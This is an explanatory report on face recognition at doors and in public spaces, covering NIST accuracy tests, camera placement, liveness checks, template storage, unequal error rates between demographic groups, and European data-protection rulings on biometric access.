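Identification tests use galleries far larger than any workforce. In February 2023, the French company IDEMIA's program correctly matched 99.88% of searches in a mugshot test with 12 million faces (Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*). NEC's best miss rate in July 2024 was 0.15%, according to ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024). In the latest results, from August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) reports first place in most scenarios and more than 40% fewer errors than its 2025 entry when matching visa photographs with border photographs.

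These results are strong evidence that current software can recognise a cooperative adult, but they do not apply to the old software that many doors still run. Grother also lists two programs from 2014, and both failed to match the two Lennon photographs. To accept the pair, one of them would have needed a threshold so low that it would also have accepted 48% of comparisons between different people.

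Even a low FNMR is noticeable at a busy entrance. If 2,000 staff each come in twice a day, an FNMR of 1.08% means about 43 failed first attempts a day, and 0.25% means ten. Nearly everyone who approaches a staff door is entitled to enter, so false rejections will far outnumber false acceptances in daily use. NIST describes the same pattern for passengers who board an aircraft by face. In abandoned-luggage detection, by contrast, nearly every case the software examines is harmless.

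### Why a camera above a corridor does worse

NIST's best results come from good pictures, so they may not apply to an operator who wants to recognise staff as they walk down the corridor, without a stop at the door. NIST says that an attendant took its visa-like photographs with a dedicated camera and made sure that the pose was uniform, the exposure good and the person without glasses. Its border photographs are of medium quality, with less consistent pose, cropping and exposure, but they too show people who have stopped at a desk.

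Grother describes a "capture envelope" within which face recognition should work. The head may turn up to 5° to the side, tilt up to 5° up or down, and lean up to 8° towards a shoulder. A corridor camera can hardly meet these limits and also get enough detail. In this example, the face is 1.6 metres above the floor and 16 centimetres wide, and the camera spreads 1,920 pixels over a 90° view:

| Camera | Angle down to the face | Width of the face |
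|---|---:|---:|
| At face height, 0.6 m away | 0° | 256 pixels |
| 3 m high, 4 m away | 19° | 36 pixels |
| 3 m high, 16 m away | 5° | 10 pixels |

The angle becomes acceptable only when the face is only ten pixels in the image. A narrower lens would restore the detail but cover much less of the corridor. The table also doesn't account for people looking at their phones, turning to colleagues or walking past the windows.

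Grother shows that poor pictures can cause false matches as well as missed ones. In one example, a picture of 32 × 24 pixels produced a high score against a different person. In another test, both the false match rate and the false non-match rate rose as heads turned further from the camera. An operator who sets the threshold for one false match in a million on portraits may therefore get many more in the corridor, with no sign that the rate has changed.

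More of the people in a corridor may also be strangers. Grother gives the example of a casino that searches 10,000 visitors a day against 500 known cheats. With a false match rate (FMR) of one in a million, the casino should expect five false alarms a day. If poor pictures raised the FMR tenfold, it would get about 50.

NIST's *Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) Face Recognition of Non-Cooperative Subjects* (2017) tested face recognition on video of people who were mostly unaware of the cameras, in places such as a sports arena and a passenger concourse. "The problem is quite hard if you don't have any cooperation from subjects", Grother said of the test, according to MeriTalk's *NIST's FIVE Report Reveals Complex Factors Behind Facial Recognition Technology*. NIST designed a follow-up, FIVE 2024, to include high cameras and people who never face the lens, and also lists distances of more than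 300 metres. Weather makes recognition harder outdoors, and the dataset in *Watchlist Challenge* (2024) includes faces in strong shadow, rain and snow.

Software has nevertheless become much more tolerant. Grother put his own 2004 portrait in a gallery with 12 million other people and searched it with ten recent programs. They ranked him first, with high scores, on pictures including one with his head turned 90° to the side, but failed on others. This is only one man's face, but it suggests that the software is dependable inside the envelope and often succeeds well outside it. A door that opens by itself, though, needs dependable performance more than occasional remarkable success, and a camera at face height costs little.

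### Checking that a live person is there

A matching program only measures how similar two faces are, so it can accept a good photograph of an authorised person. Images of faces are also much easier to obtain than images of fingerprints or irises. Grother lists social media, weddings, conferences and company websites as sources. An unattended door therefore needs a separate check for presentation attacks, in which someone shows the camera a photograph, a screen or a mask.

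A passive liveness check analyses the picture for traces of paper, a display or artificial skin, while an active one requires the user to do something, such as turn their head. Some readers add a depth or infrared sensor, which gives the software information that an ordinary picture lacks. Active checks slow everyone down, and queues at the start of the working day create a strong incentive to switch them off.

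The international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 defines how to test and report such checks. It uses two main error rates:

- The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks that the check wrongly classifies as genuine. Testers report it separately for each type of attack, because a good result against printed photographs could otherwise hide a bad one against masks.
- The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine users whom the check wrongly classifies as attackers.

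For a complete door system, testers can also measure how many attacks get past both the liveness check and the face comparison. The standard sets no pass mark, so the claim "tested to ISO 30107-3" is of little use without the figures. The number of attempts also matters, because if none of 150 attacks of one type succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2% (at 95% confidence). In the example of 2,000 staff, a BPCER of 1% would add about 40 refusals a day to those from face comparison.

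In 2023, NIST published an independent test of 82 programs for detecting attacks in ordinary camera images. Some detected two or three of the types of attack in the test, but none detected them all. Newer programs may well be better, and devices with extra sensors can use data that the tested programs didn't have. Still, a buyer should insist on separate results for each type of attack, from the exact device on offer.

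A presentation test also relies on the picture coming from the door's camera, so it does not cover the injection of false images into the system, which Grother lists as a separate kind of attack. The danger of injection is greater when an edge server receives pictures from many cameras over a network, so the server has to authenticate each camera and encrypt the connection.

Enrolment also needs protection, because software can blend two people's faces into a single picture, called a morph, that resembles both. If staff send in their own photographs, a morph could give two people access under one name. Grother reports that programs that check a single photograph for morphing do badly on unfamiliar morphing methods, and that comparing the photograph with a live picture works more generally. A company can avoid most of this problem by taking the photographs itself.

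### Where to keep the template

Where a system stores its face templates affects how many a thief could take, how quickly the operator can withdraw someone's access, and whether the door works when the network is down.

| Template kept on | What a break-in or theft exposes | Withdrawing access | If the central connection fails | For the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person's card or phone | One template | Cancel the card or phone at every door | Door works, but may miss new cancellations | Has to carry it |
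| The door device | Everyone enrolled at that door | Delete from every device | Door works, but may miss new deletions | Nothing to carry |
| An edge server | Everyone at the site | Delete once per site | Door works while the local network does | Nothing to carry |
| A central database | Everyone at every site | Delete once, and from backups | Door needs a fallback | Nothing to carry, one enrolment for all sites |

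At about 2,000 bytes each, the templates of 2,000 staff take up 4 megabytes, which any door device can hold. Security is a stronger reason than storage not to copy them to every door. A building with a hundred doors would have a hundred copies to protect, and a thief who unscrewed one reader could take all 2,000 templates. Software can produce a likeness of a face from its template.

If the template is stored on a card, the reader needs it for only a second and can then delete it. The card must carry the operator's digital signature so that the reader can detect a replaced template. With templates short enough for the card's own chip to compare, the system in the small test described earlier rejected about three in ten legitimate users. A full-size embedding avoids that loss of accuracy, but the reader has to do the comparison.

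A phone can carry out the whole face check and send the door only confirmation that its user has passed. Grother notes that Apple claims an FMR of about one in a million for Face ID, with a higher rate for twins, siblings who look alike and children under 13. The employer never receives a template, but it also doesn't control the enrolment, so it has to trust that the face enrolled on the phone is the employee's.

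Some programs index the templates in a database so that they can search it quickly, and NIST warns that removing one person from the index may not be simple. An operator should cancel the person's access rights first, which takes effect at once, and then confirm that the template is gone.

Software updates cause trouble wherever the templates are stored. The operator can't compare a new network's embeddings with the old ones, so it needs new templates for everybody. It can make these from the enrolment photographs if it has kept them, but a collection of named portraits reveals more than the templates do. Otherwise it has to photograph all 2,000 staff again and reissue or rewrite their cards. This is probably one reason old software stays in use.

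For a site with 2,000 staff, a card that stores the template seems the best default. It reduces the chance of accepting a stranger by a factor of 2,000 and leaves no gallery to steal. A gallery on the device makes more sense for a small team whose hands are full, such as 50 people in a laboratory.

### Tailgating, twins and refused employees

Even the most accurate face-matching program does not stop a second person from walking through before the door closes, after the software has correctly recognised a technician and unlocked it. Often the technician has held the door for a colleague, as most people would.

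The tracking software described earlier can count the people who cross the threshold after each authorisation and raise an alert if there is more than one. But if staff hold the door for somebody at 2% of 4,000 daily entries, the system will raise 80 alerts a day, nearly all about colleagues. A turnstile or a pair of interlocking doors physically prevents a second person from following, but it costs more, slows people down and needs an alternative for wheelchair users, so it makes sense for a server room but not for the main entrance of an office.

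A device that uses gallery search can also open the door when it recognises an employee who is only walking past. It therefore needs a sign that the person wants to enter, such as stopping within a metre of the device or pressing a button.

Identical twins are a weakness that a higher threshold can hardly fix, because a threshold that kept out the twin would often keep out the employee too. NIST tested twins separately in 2022. According to Grother, about 0.7% of people in the United States are identical twins, so a workforce of 2,000 would include about 14. Few of their twins will ever try the door, so an ordinary office can accept the risk. A high-security room needs a PIN or another factor that twins don't share. A receptionist who knows the employee may also do better than the software, since Grother lists twins and siblings among the cases where people can outperform it.

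Refusing an employee is by far the most frequent failure. Grother names very poor pictures, long-term ageing and injury among the main causes of the errors that remain. Adults age slowly, so new photographs every few years deal with ageing. Camera height is easier to overlook. A camera set for average height points up at tall people, and NIST notes that photographing tall people can tilt the head in the picture and cause missed matches. Someone who is too tall for the camera will fail every morning, however low the average FNMR is. A second attempt also helps less than it would if failures were independent, because the cap or bandage that caused the first failure will usually cause the second. With independent failures, 43 failed first attempts a day would leave only about one employee outside every two days after a second try.

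The operator should therefore look at failures per person as well as the overall rate, and give those who fail repeatedly an equally quick way in. That alternative also limits how secure the entrance is. If the door accepts a card alone after three failed attempts, anyone with a stolen card can get in, even if the FMR is one in a million. Having a guard compare the visitor with the photograph on a card is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because Grother reports that software is far better at comparing unfamiliar faces than people are, especially when those people are tired or in a hurry. A card with a PIN, or a receptionist who knows the staff, is a better fallback.

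## Unequal errors between groups of people

Face recognition makes more mistakes with some groups of people than with others, even with the same camera and threshold. An average error rate hides these differences. It also hides repeated failures for one person, such as an employee the system fails to recognize every morning because they are too tall for the camera.

When face recognition controls a staff door, a false match admits a stranger and a false non-match shuts out an employee. Other systems compare passers-by with a watchlist of people whom the police or a shop want to find. In these systems, a false match can get an innocent person stopped, and a false non-match lets a wanted person walk past. Almost nobody who passes such a camera is on the list, so unequal false match rates harm bystanders, as NIST notes. The harm from a false match at a door is easier to overlook because the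 stranger benefits. But the access log will show the name of the employee whose template matched, so staff whose faces the software more easily confuses with other people's are more likely to have to explain an entry they never made.

### How one threshold gives two error rates

Suppose a building stores 2,000 templates and uses one threshold for everybody. At that threshold, the false match rate (FMR) is one in a million in group A and one in 100,000 in group B. By the gallery-size formula, a stranger has about a 0.2% chance of getting in if the stranger and all the templates belong to group A, and about a 2% chance if they all belong to group B.

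A small shift in the scores can cause a tenfold gap like this. If the scores of strangers in group A followed a bell curve, an FMR of one in a million would put the threshold 4.75 standard deviations above their average. If group B's scores were just half a standard deviation higher, about ten times as many strangers would score above the threshold. The same shift has less effect on false non-matches because they are more common. It would raise a rate of 1% to about 3.4%. Real scores don't follow the curve exactly, but this helps explain why the gaps in false matches are usually much larger than the gaps in false non-matches.

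The two errors also have partly different causes. NIST attributes unequal false matches mainly to developers who did not train their networks on diverse faces, or did not train them to equalise the error between groups. A network trained on few faces from a group learns fewer of the details that distinguish the group's members. These false matches occur even with excellent photographs.

False non-matches depend more on the photography. According to NIST, two pictures of the same person can look less alike when poor lighting underexposes dark skin or overexposes fair skin, or when the camera is at the wrong height for someone very tall or short. Age affects both errors. Older people and children have more false matches, while teenagers' faces change quickly, which leads to false non-matches. Grother describes a test of a 2024 Clearview AI program in which searches ten years after enrolment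 missed 15.5% of females and 22.3% of males enrolled as young teenagers. The program was most accurate for people enrolled between the ages of 30 and 60.

The make-up of the gallery can widen or hide a gap. Software mostly confuses people with others of the same sex, origin and similar age. NIST therefore estimates the number of false matches in group *i* as

$$p_i\sum_j \text{FMR}_{ij}\,n_j$$

where *pᵢ* is the number of people from that group whom the software searches, *nⱼ* is the number of templates from group *j*, and FMRᵢⱼ is how often the software confuses the two groups. Suppose that it never confuses A with B. If only 200 of the building's 2,000 templates belong to group B, a stranger's chance of getting in is 0.18% for A and 0.2% for B, so the gap almost disappears although the software is unchanged.

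If a watchlist contains 1,000 people from each group, the chance that a passer-by triggers a false alert is 0.1% in group A and 1% in group B. A crowd of 9,000 people from A and 1,000 from B would then produce about nine false alerts for A and ten for B, so a tenth of the crowd would receive more than half of the false alerts. If police arrest members of one group more often and build the watchlist from custody photographs, they also raise the risk of a false match for innocent members of that group.

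### From Gender Shades to NIST's current tables

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the best-known study of this subject, tested three commercial programs that classify a face as male or female. It used photographs of 1,270 parliamentarians from three African and three European countries. The highest error rate was 34.7% for darker-skinned women, compared with at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. The study showed that a good average can hide very poor results for one group. It did not test face matching, so it gives no false match rate.

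NIST (2019) tested face matching with 189 programs and 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false non-match rates usually differed by a factor of less than three. False matches were most common among people from East Asia and from West and East Africa, and least common among Eastern Europeans. They were also more common among women than men. Several programs from Chinese developers had low false match rates for East Asian faces, which is good evidence that the training data matter.

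In an example from NIST's current material, a program from Innovatrics had a threshold with a nominal FMR of about one in 33,000. At that threshold, the actual rate on high-quality portraits was one in 16,000 for comparisons between Polish men aged 20 to 35, one in 200 between Kenyan women aged 20 or younger, and one in 72 between Nigerian women over 65.

For its tables on gallery searches, NIST used 858,098 visa-like photographs and a gallery of 727,975 border photographs, covering men and women from four regions. The main measure is the false positive identification rate (FPIR), the share of searches for people outside the gallery that return a match. NIST set each program's threshold to give an FPIR of 0.2% for East European women. With one program, the rate for East Asian women was about 200 times higher, or roughly 40%. The gallery contained 3.4 times as many East Asian women as East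 European women, but the software accounts for the remaining factor of about 60. With another program, no group's rate was more than three times that of East European women.

Buyers can therefore avoid most of the gap by choosing the right program, but the industry as a whole has not closed it. In *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, Singal (2026) reports that the differences remained in the September 2026 results.

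### Tests of UK police software

The UK tests show what can happen when a police force runs older software at a low threshold. National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID 5.5, which police use to search the Police National Database, a central system, after an incident. At a low setting, the laboratory found these rates, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database:

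| Group | FPIR | Searches with a wrong result, per 10,000 |
|---|---:|---:|
| White people | 0.04% | 4 |
| Asian people | 4% | 400 |
| Black people | 5.5% | 550 |
| Black men | 0.4% | 40 |
| Black women | 9.9% | 990 |

The difference between black men and black women is about as striking as the difference between ethnic groups. Reporting results only by ethnicity would have hidden it. Reports of the findings disagree on age, with one listing young people among those with more errors and another listing older people.

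Police already had a way to reduce the gap. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces successfully lobbied for the biased system after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. Investigators had an incentive to prefer longer lists, and the people wrongly on them had no say. The ICO, the UK data protection regulator, says in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office.

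The software was also out of date. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the current version was 5.9, and Cognitec said its upgrades had significantly reduced bias. The Home Office said it had bought a new program with no statistically significant bias and would test it in early 2026, according to Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*.

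University of Cambridge researchers recruited nearly 200 people to test Essex Police's van-mounted cameras during a live deployment. Vibe 107.6's *Essex Police pauses use of live facial recognition cameras* reports that the software recognised about half of the people on the watchlist and was significantly more likely to identify black people than people from other ethnic groups. A white person on the list was therefore more likely to walk past unnoticed. This result alone doesn't show that black people who weren't on the list had more false alerts, although a program that generally gave black people's faces higher match scores would cause both problems.

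Essex Police paused the cameras and later said it believed a software update had corrected the problem. Its list of evidence on bias, in Essex Police (2026), includes a July 2022 US government study of the Corsight program that the supplier had provided. Corsight's NIST results from the same month show why a buyer needs both error rates. In its worst group, the false non-match rate was 1.01 times the geometric mean across groups, which is almost perfect equality, but the false match rate was 20.63 times the mean, according to Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*. In March 2026, the National Physical Laboratory published a test of a newer version, *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition*. The laboratory reused the method and dataset from its 2023 test of NEC's software, which makes the two products easier to compare.

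### Are the gaps too small to matter?

Defenders of the technology argue that the best programs treat groups almost equally. ITIF's *The Critics Were Wrong* (2020) cites 17 leading programs in NIST's 2019 data that failed to match black women at most 0.49% of the time and white men at most 0.85%. These false non-match rates are a strong reply to concerns about employees being wrongly refused at a staff door, but they don't address the main complaint about watchlists, which is about false matches.

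The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* cites a program with a false match rate of 0.1% for black women, 0.025% for black men and 0.01% for white men. The association stresses that all these rates are at or below 0.1%. That is a fair point about a single comparison, but a gallery search makes many. If someone who is not in the gallery were compared with 2,000 templates from their own group, and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false match would be 86% for a black woman and 18% for a white man. An operator would need a much stricter threshold for such a search, and the gap between the groups could remain even then.

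Results from street use are better than this example suggests, and they show that false alerts can be rare in absolute terms. POST, the UK Parliament's science office, reports that 2,067 of the 2,077 alerts from the Metropolitan Police's live cameras in 2024–25 were correct, at a threshold of 0.6. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that the software in a trial by London's rail police scanned more than 500,000 faces and made one false match.

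Results based on only a few errors are weak evidence that error rates are equal between groups. Suppose 15% of passers-by belong to a group whose false match rate is three times everyone else's. On average, that group would receive 3.5 of every ten false alerts, compared with 1.5 if the rates were equal. With only ten false alerts, a conventional significance test would detect the difference less than half the time. A police force could therefore truthfully report "no statistically significant bias" while one group faced three times the risk of a false match.

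Differences in error rates between groups also depend on the match threshold. For the NEC software that the laboratory tested in 2023, the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy reports no significant variation by race, age or gender in false positives at 0.6 or above. At 0.58 and 0.56, false positives increased and significantly more of them involved black people, according to Computer Weekly. An operator who lowers the threshold slightly to catch more suspects can therefore make false positives unequal between groups. The defenders are right about some current programs at strict thresholds, but a buyer cannot apply their figures to an older program or a looser threshold.

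### Who event rules flag

Software that never recognises a face can still affect groups unequally. A loitering rule, for example, measures how long a person stays in a zone, which puts slow walkers at a disadvantage. If the zone is 40 metres long and the limit is 60 seconds, a person who walks at 1.3 metres a second leaves after 31 seconds. Someone with a walking frame, at 0.6 metres a second, takes 67 seconds and triggers an alert. The tracker and the timer both worked correctly, so the alert would count as correct in a test of precision.

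Rules on sitting or lying down mostly flag people who have nowhere else to rest, including homeless people. The French software also sometimes mistook homeless people for abandoned objects. Older people and wheelchair users waiting for assistance may also stay in one place longer than other passengers. Better detection would not reduce alerts caused by the rules themselves, but an operator can reduce them by excluding benches and help points from the zone, or by asking staff to offer help instead of moving people on.

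Camera placement has a similar effect. If two districts have the same number of incidents per street but one has four times as many cameras, the software will record about four times as many incidents there. A manager who uses those records to place the next cameras will probably choose the same district again. To compare places fairly, the operator has to divide alerts by the area and hours the cameras covered, and by the number of people who passed.

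Research on pedestrian detectors comes largely from work on self-driving cars. *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019) found that standard detectors performed worse on pedestrians with darker skin, and that neither the time of day nor partly hidden bodies explained the difference. *Bias Behind the Wheel*, a later test of eight pedestrian detectors, found a larger gap by age, with children missed more often than adults. A camera above a station hall has a different angle and lighting from one on a car, so these results are a reason to test station software but can't be used to estimate its error rates.

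There seems to be even less evidence on disability. The London station trial counted wheelchairs but published no error rate for them. Someone on crutches or in a wheelchair moves differently from most people in the training footage, so a program that detects falls or fights from limb positions could easily misread their movements. Operators should include disabled volunteers in staged tests of these functions.

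### Thresholds, lighting and local tests

NIST recommends setting the threshold for the group with the highest false positive rate. In the example of A and B, raising the threshold by half a standard deviation would lower B's false match rate to about one in a million. It would also refuse more staff. If genuine scores have the same spread, the false non-match rate would rise from 1% to about 3.4%, or from 40 to about 135 failed first attempts a day among 2,000 staff who each enter twice. The higher rate is acceptable for a server room but a nuisance at the main entrance, where it would be better to buy a program whose error rates differ less between groups.

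Setting a separate threshold for each group would avoid making the door stricter for everyone, but NIST notes that a system usually cannot reconfigure itself according to who is in the picture. It would have to estimate the person's sex and ethnic origin, which would add errors and create a sensitive record. If the door uses cards, the card identifies which template to check, so the operator could set a threshold for each employee without assigning anyone to a group. This would require comparing each employee's template beforehand with millions of strangers' faces, including enough people who resemble that employee.

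Better lighting and an adjustable camera mainly reduce false non-matches. They are cheap and worth having, but they will not correct a network that matches the well-lit faces of two different people.

Local tests work well for finding people whom the door refuses, because the operator can ask staff from every group to try it repeatedly. Rare false matches are harder to measure. A company with 2,000 employees can make nearly two million comparisons by pairing every template with every other, but a group of 200 provides only 19,900. If none of these produced a false match, the group's true rate could still be as high as about one in 6,600 (at 95% confidence), even assuming the comparisons were independent. That is 15 times group B's rate in the example. The company therefore also needs results from large external tests of the exact version and threshold it will use.

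### Whether reviewers correct the software

Operators often rely on a human reviewer to check each match. In some police searches, the software has no threshold and always returns a fixed number of candidates, perhaps eight. If the person in the picture is not in the database, all eight are wrong, so only the reviewer and other evidence can prevent a mistake.

People find it difficult to review lists of candidate faces. In a 2015 experiment that Grother cites, David White and colleagues gave people such lists from a passport system. They made errors on more than half of the lists for adult faces. Passport officers who used the system daily did no better than students, so experience alone evidently does not make someone a good reviewer. Specialist examiners did better by 20 percentage points. A 2018 comparison, which Grother also presents, found large differences in accuracy within each group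 of human experts, so an employer should test individual reviewers before relying on them.

Human review can also leave the inequality intact. If the software produces 100 false matches in group B and 10 in group A, and reviewers reject 80% in both groups, 20 remain in B and 2 in A, which is still a ratio of ten to one. If reviewers reject only 60% in group B, 40 remain there and the ratio doubles to 20 to one. This is realistic, because Grother lists unfamiliar demographic groups among the conditions in which people do worst compared with software.

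Human involvement did not prevent the wrongful arrests of Robert Williams in Michigan and Nijeer Parks in New Jersey, both black men, after false matches. Reviewers can still sometimes rule out a match by spotting a small feature, such as a mole, in only one of the pictures. They are much better placed to correct an event alert than a face match, because it takes no skill with faces.

The most useful check on a face match is often evidence from outside the picture. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026) recommends checking where the person was at the time, looking for other links to the scene and asking a second trained person to compare the faces. CaraComp sells face comparison software, but the advice is sound. The second reviewer should not know the first one's answer or the software's score. Otherwise, the two may agree only because both trusted the software.

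## Consent, necessity and alternatives at the door

An operator would need a legal justification for scanning people's faces at a door even if face recognition made equally few errors with everyone. In the European Union, an employer, school, landlord, stadium or airport can rarely insist on a face scan, but it can sometimes offer one if people who refuse can get in another way and are no worse off. Compulsory scans are easier to justify at sites with an unusual need for security, especially if legislation supports them.

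### The legal steps in Europe

The GDPR puts biometric data used to identify people in a special category, together with data about health and religion. Nobody may process such data unless one of a short list of exceptions applies. In EDPB's *Opinion 11/2024 on the use of facial recognition* (2024), the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, confirms that this covers verification against a single template as well as searches of a gallery. An operator therefore has to answer several questions:

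1. What is the legal basis? The operator needs an ordinary one under Article 6 and an exception under Article 9. The likeliest exceptions are explicit consent, obligations under employment law and a substantial public interest.
2. If the operator relies on consent, can people really refuse? They must be able to withdraw consent easily, and refusal must not cost them money, a benefit or a significantly longer wait.
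3. Is the scan necessary, or would something less intrusive achieve the same purpose equally well?
4. Is it proportionate? A minor gain in convenience may not justify the effect on people's rights.
5. Has the operator assessed the risks in advance? Article 35 requires an impact assessment when the risk is likely to be high. If it remains high despite safeguards, the operator has to consult the regulator.

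The EDPB points out that a scan at the door must be necessary and proportionate even when people have explicitly agreed to it, so consent alone does not make it lawful.

### Where people cannot easily refuse

Employees are the clearest example of people who may not be able to consent freely. According to DLA Piper, Serco Leisure introduced face recognition and fingerprint scanning at 38 British leisure centres in May 2017 to record staff attendance. In February 2024 the ICO, which enforces the UK's version of the GDPR, ordered Serco, its Jersey company and seven community trusts to stop, according to its *Serco Leisure Operating Limited and relevant associated Trusts* (2024). The systems covered more than 2,000 employees.

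Slaughter and May's *ICO’s Serco enforcement for biometric data use* explains that Serco had established neither a lawful basis nor an exception for biometric data. It had not actively offered staff another way to clock in, and presented the scan as a requirement for getting paid. The regulator thought that few employees would feel able to say no. Serco argued that staff had abused earlier systems, but it had not shown that this was widespread or that disciplining the people responsible would not work.

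Serco replied that the scans made clocking in "easier and simpler", that staff had received them well and that outside lawyers had approved them, according to National Technology News' *ICO orders leisure firm to stop using facial recognition to monitor staff*. Most staff may have liked the system, but that did not help colleagues who objected.

In 2019 the Swedish data protection authority fined the municipality of Skellefteå 200,000 kronor, about €20,000, after a high school used face recognition for three weeks to record the attendance of 22 pupils. The pupils' families had consented, but the authority rejected this consent because pupils depend on the school. It also found that the school could take attendance less intrusively.

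In February 2020, the administrative court in Marseille, France, annulled a regional council's decision to try face recognition at the entrances of two high schools, one in Marseille and one in Nice. The region planned to collect signed consent forms, but the court held that a signature was not enough because pupils are under the school's authority. It also found that the region had not shown that badges, supplemented by ordinary cameras if necessary, would be insufficient.

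Gym members have more freedom because they can join another gym, but Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) has also fined gyms. The chain Supera made face recognition the only way in. Its owner admitted the infringement and paid voluntarily, which reduced three fines totalling €160,000 to €96,000, according to El Cronista's *Multan con más de 90.000 euros a una cadena de gimnasios*. Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025) lists a €27,000 fine for another gym with compulsory biometric entry.

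The same reasoning should apply to a landlord. A tenant who must choose between a face scan and staying outside has hardly consented freely, and the landlord could easily provide a key or fob instead.

### When the alternative works too well

The Spanish football club Osasuna installed optional face recognition at its stadium entrances in 2022. Supporters who wanted to use it sent a selfie and a scanned identity document and gave explicit consent, while everyone else could still use a ticket, according to datenschutz notizen's *GDPR and Biometric Data*. About 2,000 season-ticket holders, a quarter of the total, used it in the 2023/24 season, according to ID Tech Wire's *Spanish Football Club Fined €200,000 Over Stadium Facial Recognition System*.

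In December 2024 the AEPD nevertheless fined the club €200,000, banned the system and ordered the club to delete the data, StadiumDB's *Spain* (2025) reports. The regulator ruled that consent alone could not justify the scans. Osasuna announced an appeal to Spain's National Court. Burgos, another Spanish club, had received the same fine for fingerprint entry, but admitted the infringement and paid €120,000.

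In the Osasuna case, the tests for consent and necessity conflict. Fans can freely consent to face recognition only if they can enter with a ticket instead, but having that option also suggests that face recognition is unnecessary. If a regulator treated every working alternative as proof that biometrics were unnecessary, hardly any voluntary biometric system could be lawful.

On 3 December 2026, the AEPD announced a new guide to biometric access control (AEPD, 2026). According to El Derecho's *La AEPD publica una nueva guía sobre el tratamiento de datos biométricos* (2026), the existence of a card or code does not by itself make a biometric system unnecessary. The operator must check and document whether a less intrusive method would serve the purpose equally well. Explicit consent can be valid if people have a real alternative, which need not be identical. In some sectors, though, the AEPD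 considers consent insufficient and wants legislation.

This seems a better test because it makes the answer depend on what the operator is trying to achieve. A ticket works as well as a face for checking that a supporter has paid, but less well for keeping out a banned supporter, who can borrow a friend's ticket. The guide is too new for anyone to know how strictly the AEPD will judge "equally well", and it does not cancel earlier fines.

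### Four ways to store a passenger's face

The effect of design is hard to isolate in most of these cases because the operators also had different purposes. The EDPB's airport opinion is more helpful because it compares different storage arrangements for the same purpose. It concerns passengers who agree to use face recognition to move faster through security, bag drop, boarding or lounge entry.

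| Where the template is | Who controls it | Comparison | Example of storage period | EDPB's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger's phone or a printed code | Passenger | 1:1 | Until the passport expires | Can be lawful with safeguards |
| Airport database | Passenger, who holds the key | 1:1 | A year after the last flight | Can be lawful if the airport justifies the period |
| Airport database | Airport, which holds the keys | 1:N | 48 hours | Incompatible with data protection by design |
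| Airline's cloud | Airline or its provider | 1:N | As long as the customer has an account | Incompatible with data protection by design |

In the phone version, the airport enrols the passenger once and keeps no copy of the template. The passenger's app shows a QR code that contains the encrypted template. At the checkpoint, a device scans the code, photographs the passenger, compares the two templates and deletes them. The staff or gate receives only the result. The passenger can withdraw by deleting the template from the phone.

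If the airport keeps both the gallery of enrolled faces and its encryption keys, one breach could expose everyone in it. Deleting the data after 48 hours did not change the EDPB's conclusion, because the airport could speed up the queue in a less intrusive way.

Edge computing is not enough to make a system lawful. A gallery on a server inside the terminal fails the EDPB's test even if no data leaves the building. Encrypted templates on the same server can pass if only the passengers have the keys. The EDPB does recommend edge computing for the matching itself, which it wants done on the passenger's phone or at the checkpoint, by a device that is disconnected from the network while it works.

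EU law has no general requirement to check that the name on a boarding pass matches an identity document. Where staff do not already make that check, the EDPB's *Facial recognition at airports* concludes that the airport should not introduce it using facial recognition. Even the phone version would collect more data than such a checkpoint needs.

These conclusions do not automatically apply to other entrances. The EDPB excluded airport staff, children and law enforcement, and it did not decide whether passengers' consent would be valid. Still, its objections to a central gallery would apply equally to a large office. EU legislators have made a similar distinction for people who work through digital platforms. Their employers may use biometrics to verify a claimed identity, but not to identify someone by searching a database.

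### The fine for Spain's airports

Aena, which runs most Spanish airports, had used the kind of system that the EDPB rejected. It began trials in 2019, registered more than 62,000 users and searched for each passenger in a central gallery, according to Biometric Update's *Spanish airport operator Aena fined $11M over biometric boarding program*. Aena suspended the programme in June 2024, a month after the EDPB's opinion.

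In November 2025 the AEPD fined Aena €10,043,002 for an inadequate impact assessment. The AEPD's *Resolución de 4 de marzo de 2026* (2026) confirms the amount. Aena had not shown why it needed biometrics instead of QR codes, digital boarding passes or document scans. The AEPD also criticised the central storage and the information passengers received before consenting.

Aena (2025) said it would challenge the fine in court, arguing that passengers had consented, that no data had leaked and that it had carried out impact assessments before starting. The last argument is central to the case, and a court may judge it differently from the regulator. The other two are weaker, because consent does not remove the need to compare alternatives, and an impact assessment has to consider the harm a breach could cause before one happens.

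The fine does not rule out face recognition at airports. According to The Spanish Eye's *Spain suspends biometric processing inside all major airports* (2025), Aena may resume once it has completed a valid assessment. It would then have to decide what the system is for. Aena's statement describes a faster and better experience for passengers, whereas AEPD's *Resolución sobre solicitud de acceso a la información pública*, a 2026 refusal to release the full case file, also mentions higher levels of security. If the purpose is security, a QR code may no longer be an equal alternative, because a passenger can pass it to someone else.

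### A police site that passed

In 2025 the AEPD accepted compulsory face checks at a site of the Guardia Civil, a Spanish police force. Its reply, *Consulta Previa (Art. 36 RGPD)*, concerns a complex of buildings with staff, visitors and some residents. The system compares each person with one template, which that person keeps, and there is no central database. The terminals are isolated, the templates expire, and the camera recognises only the person directly in front of it.

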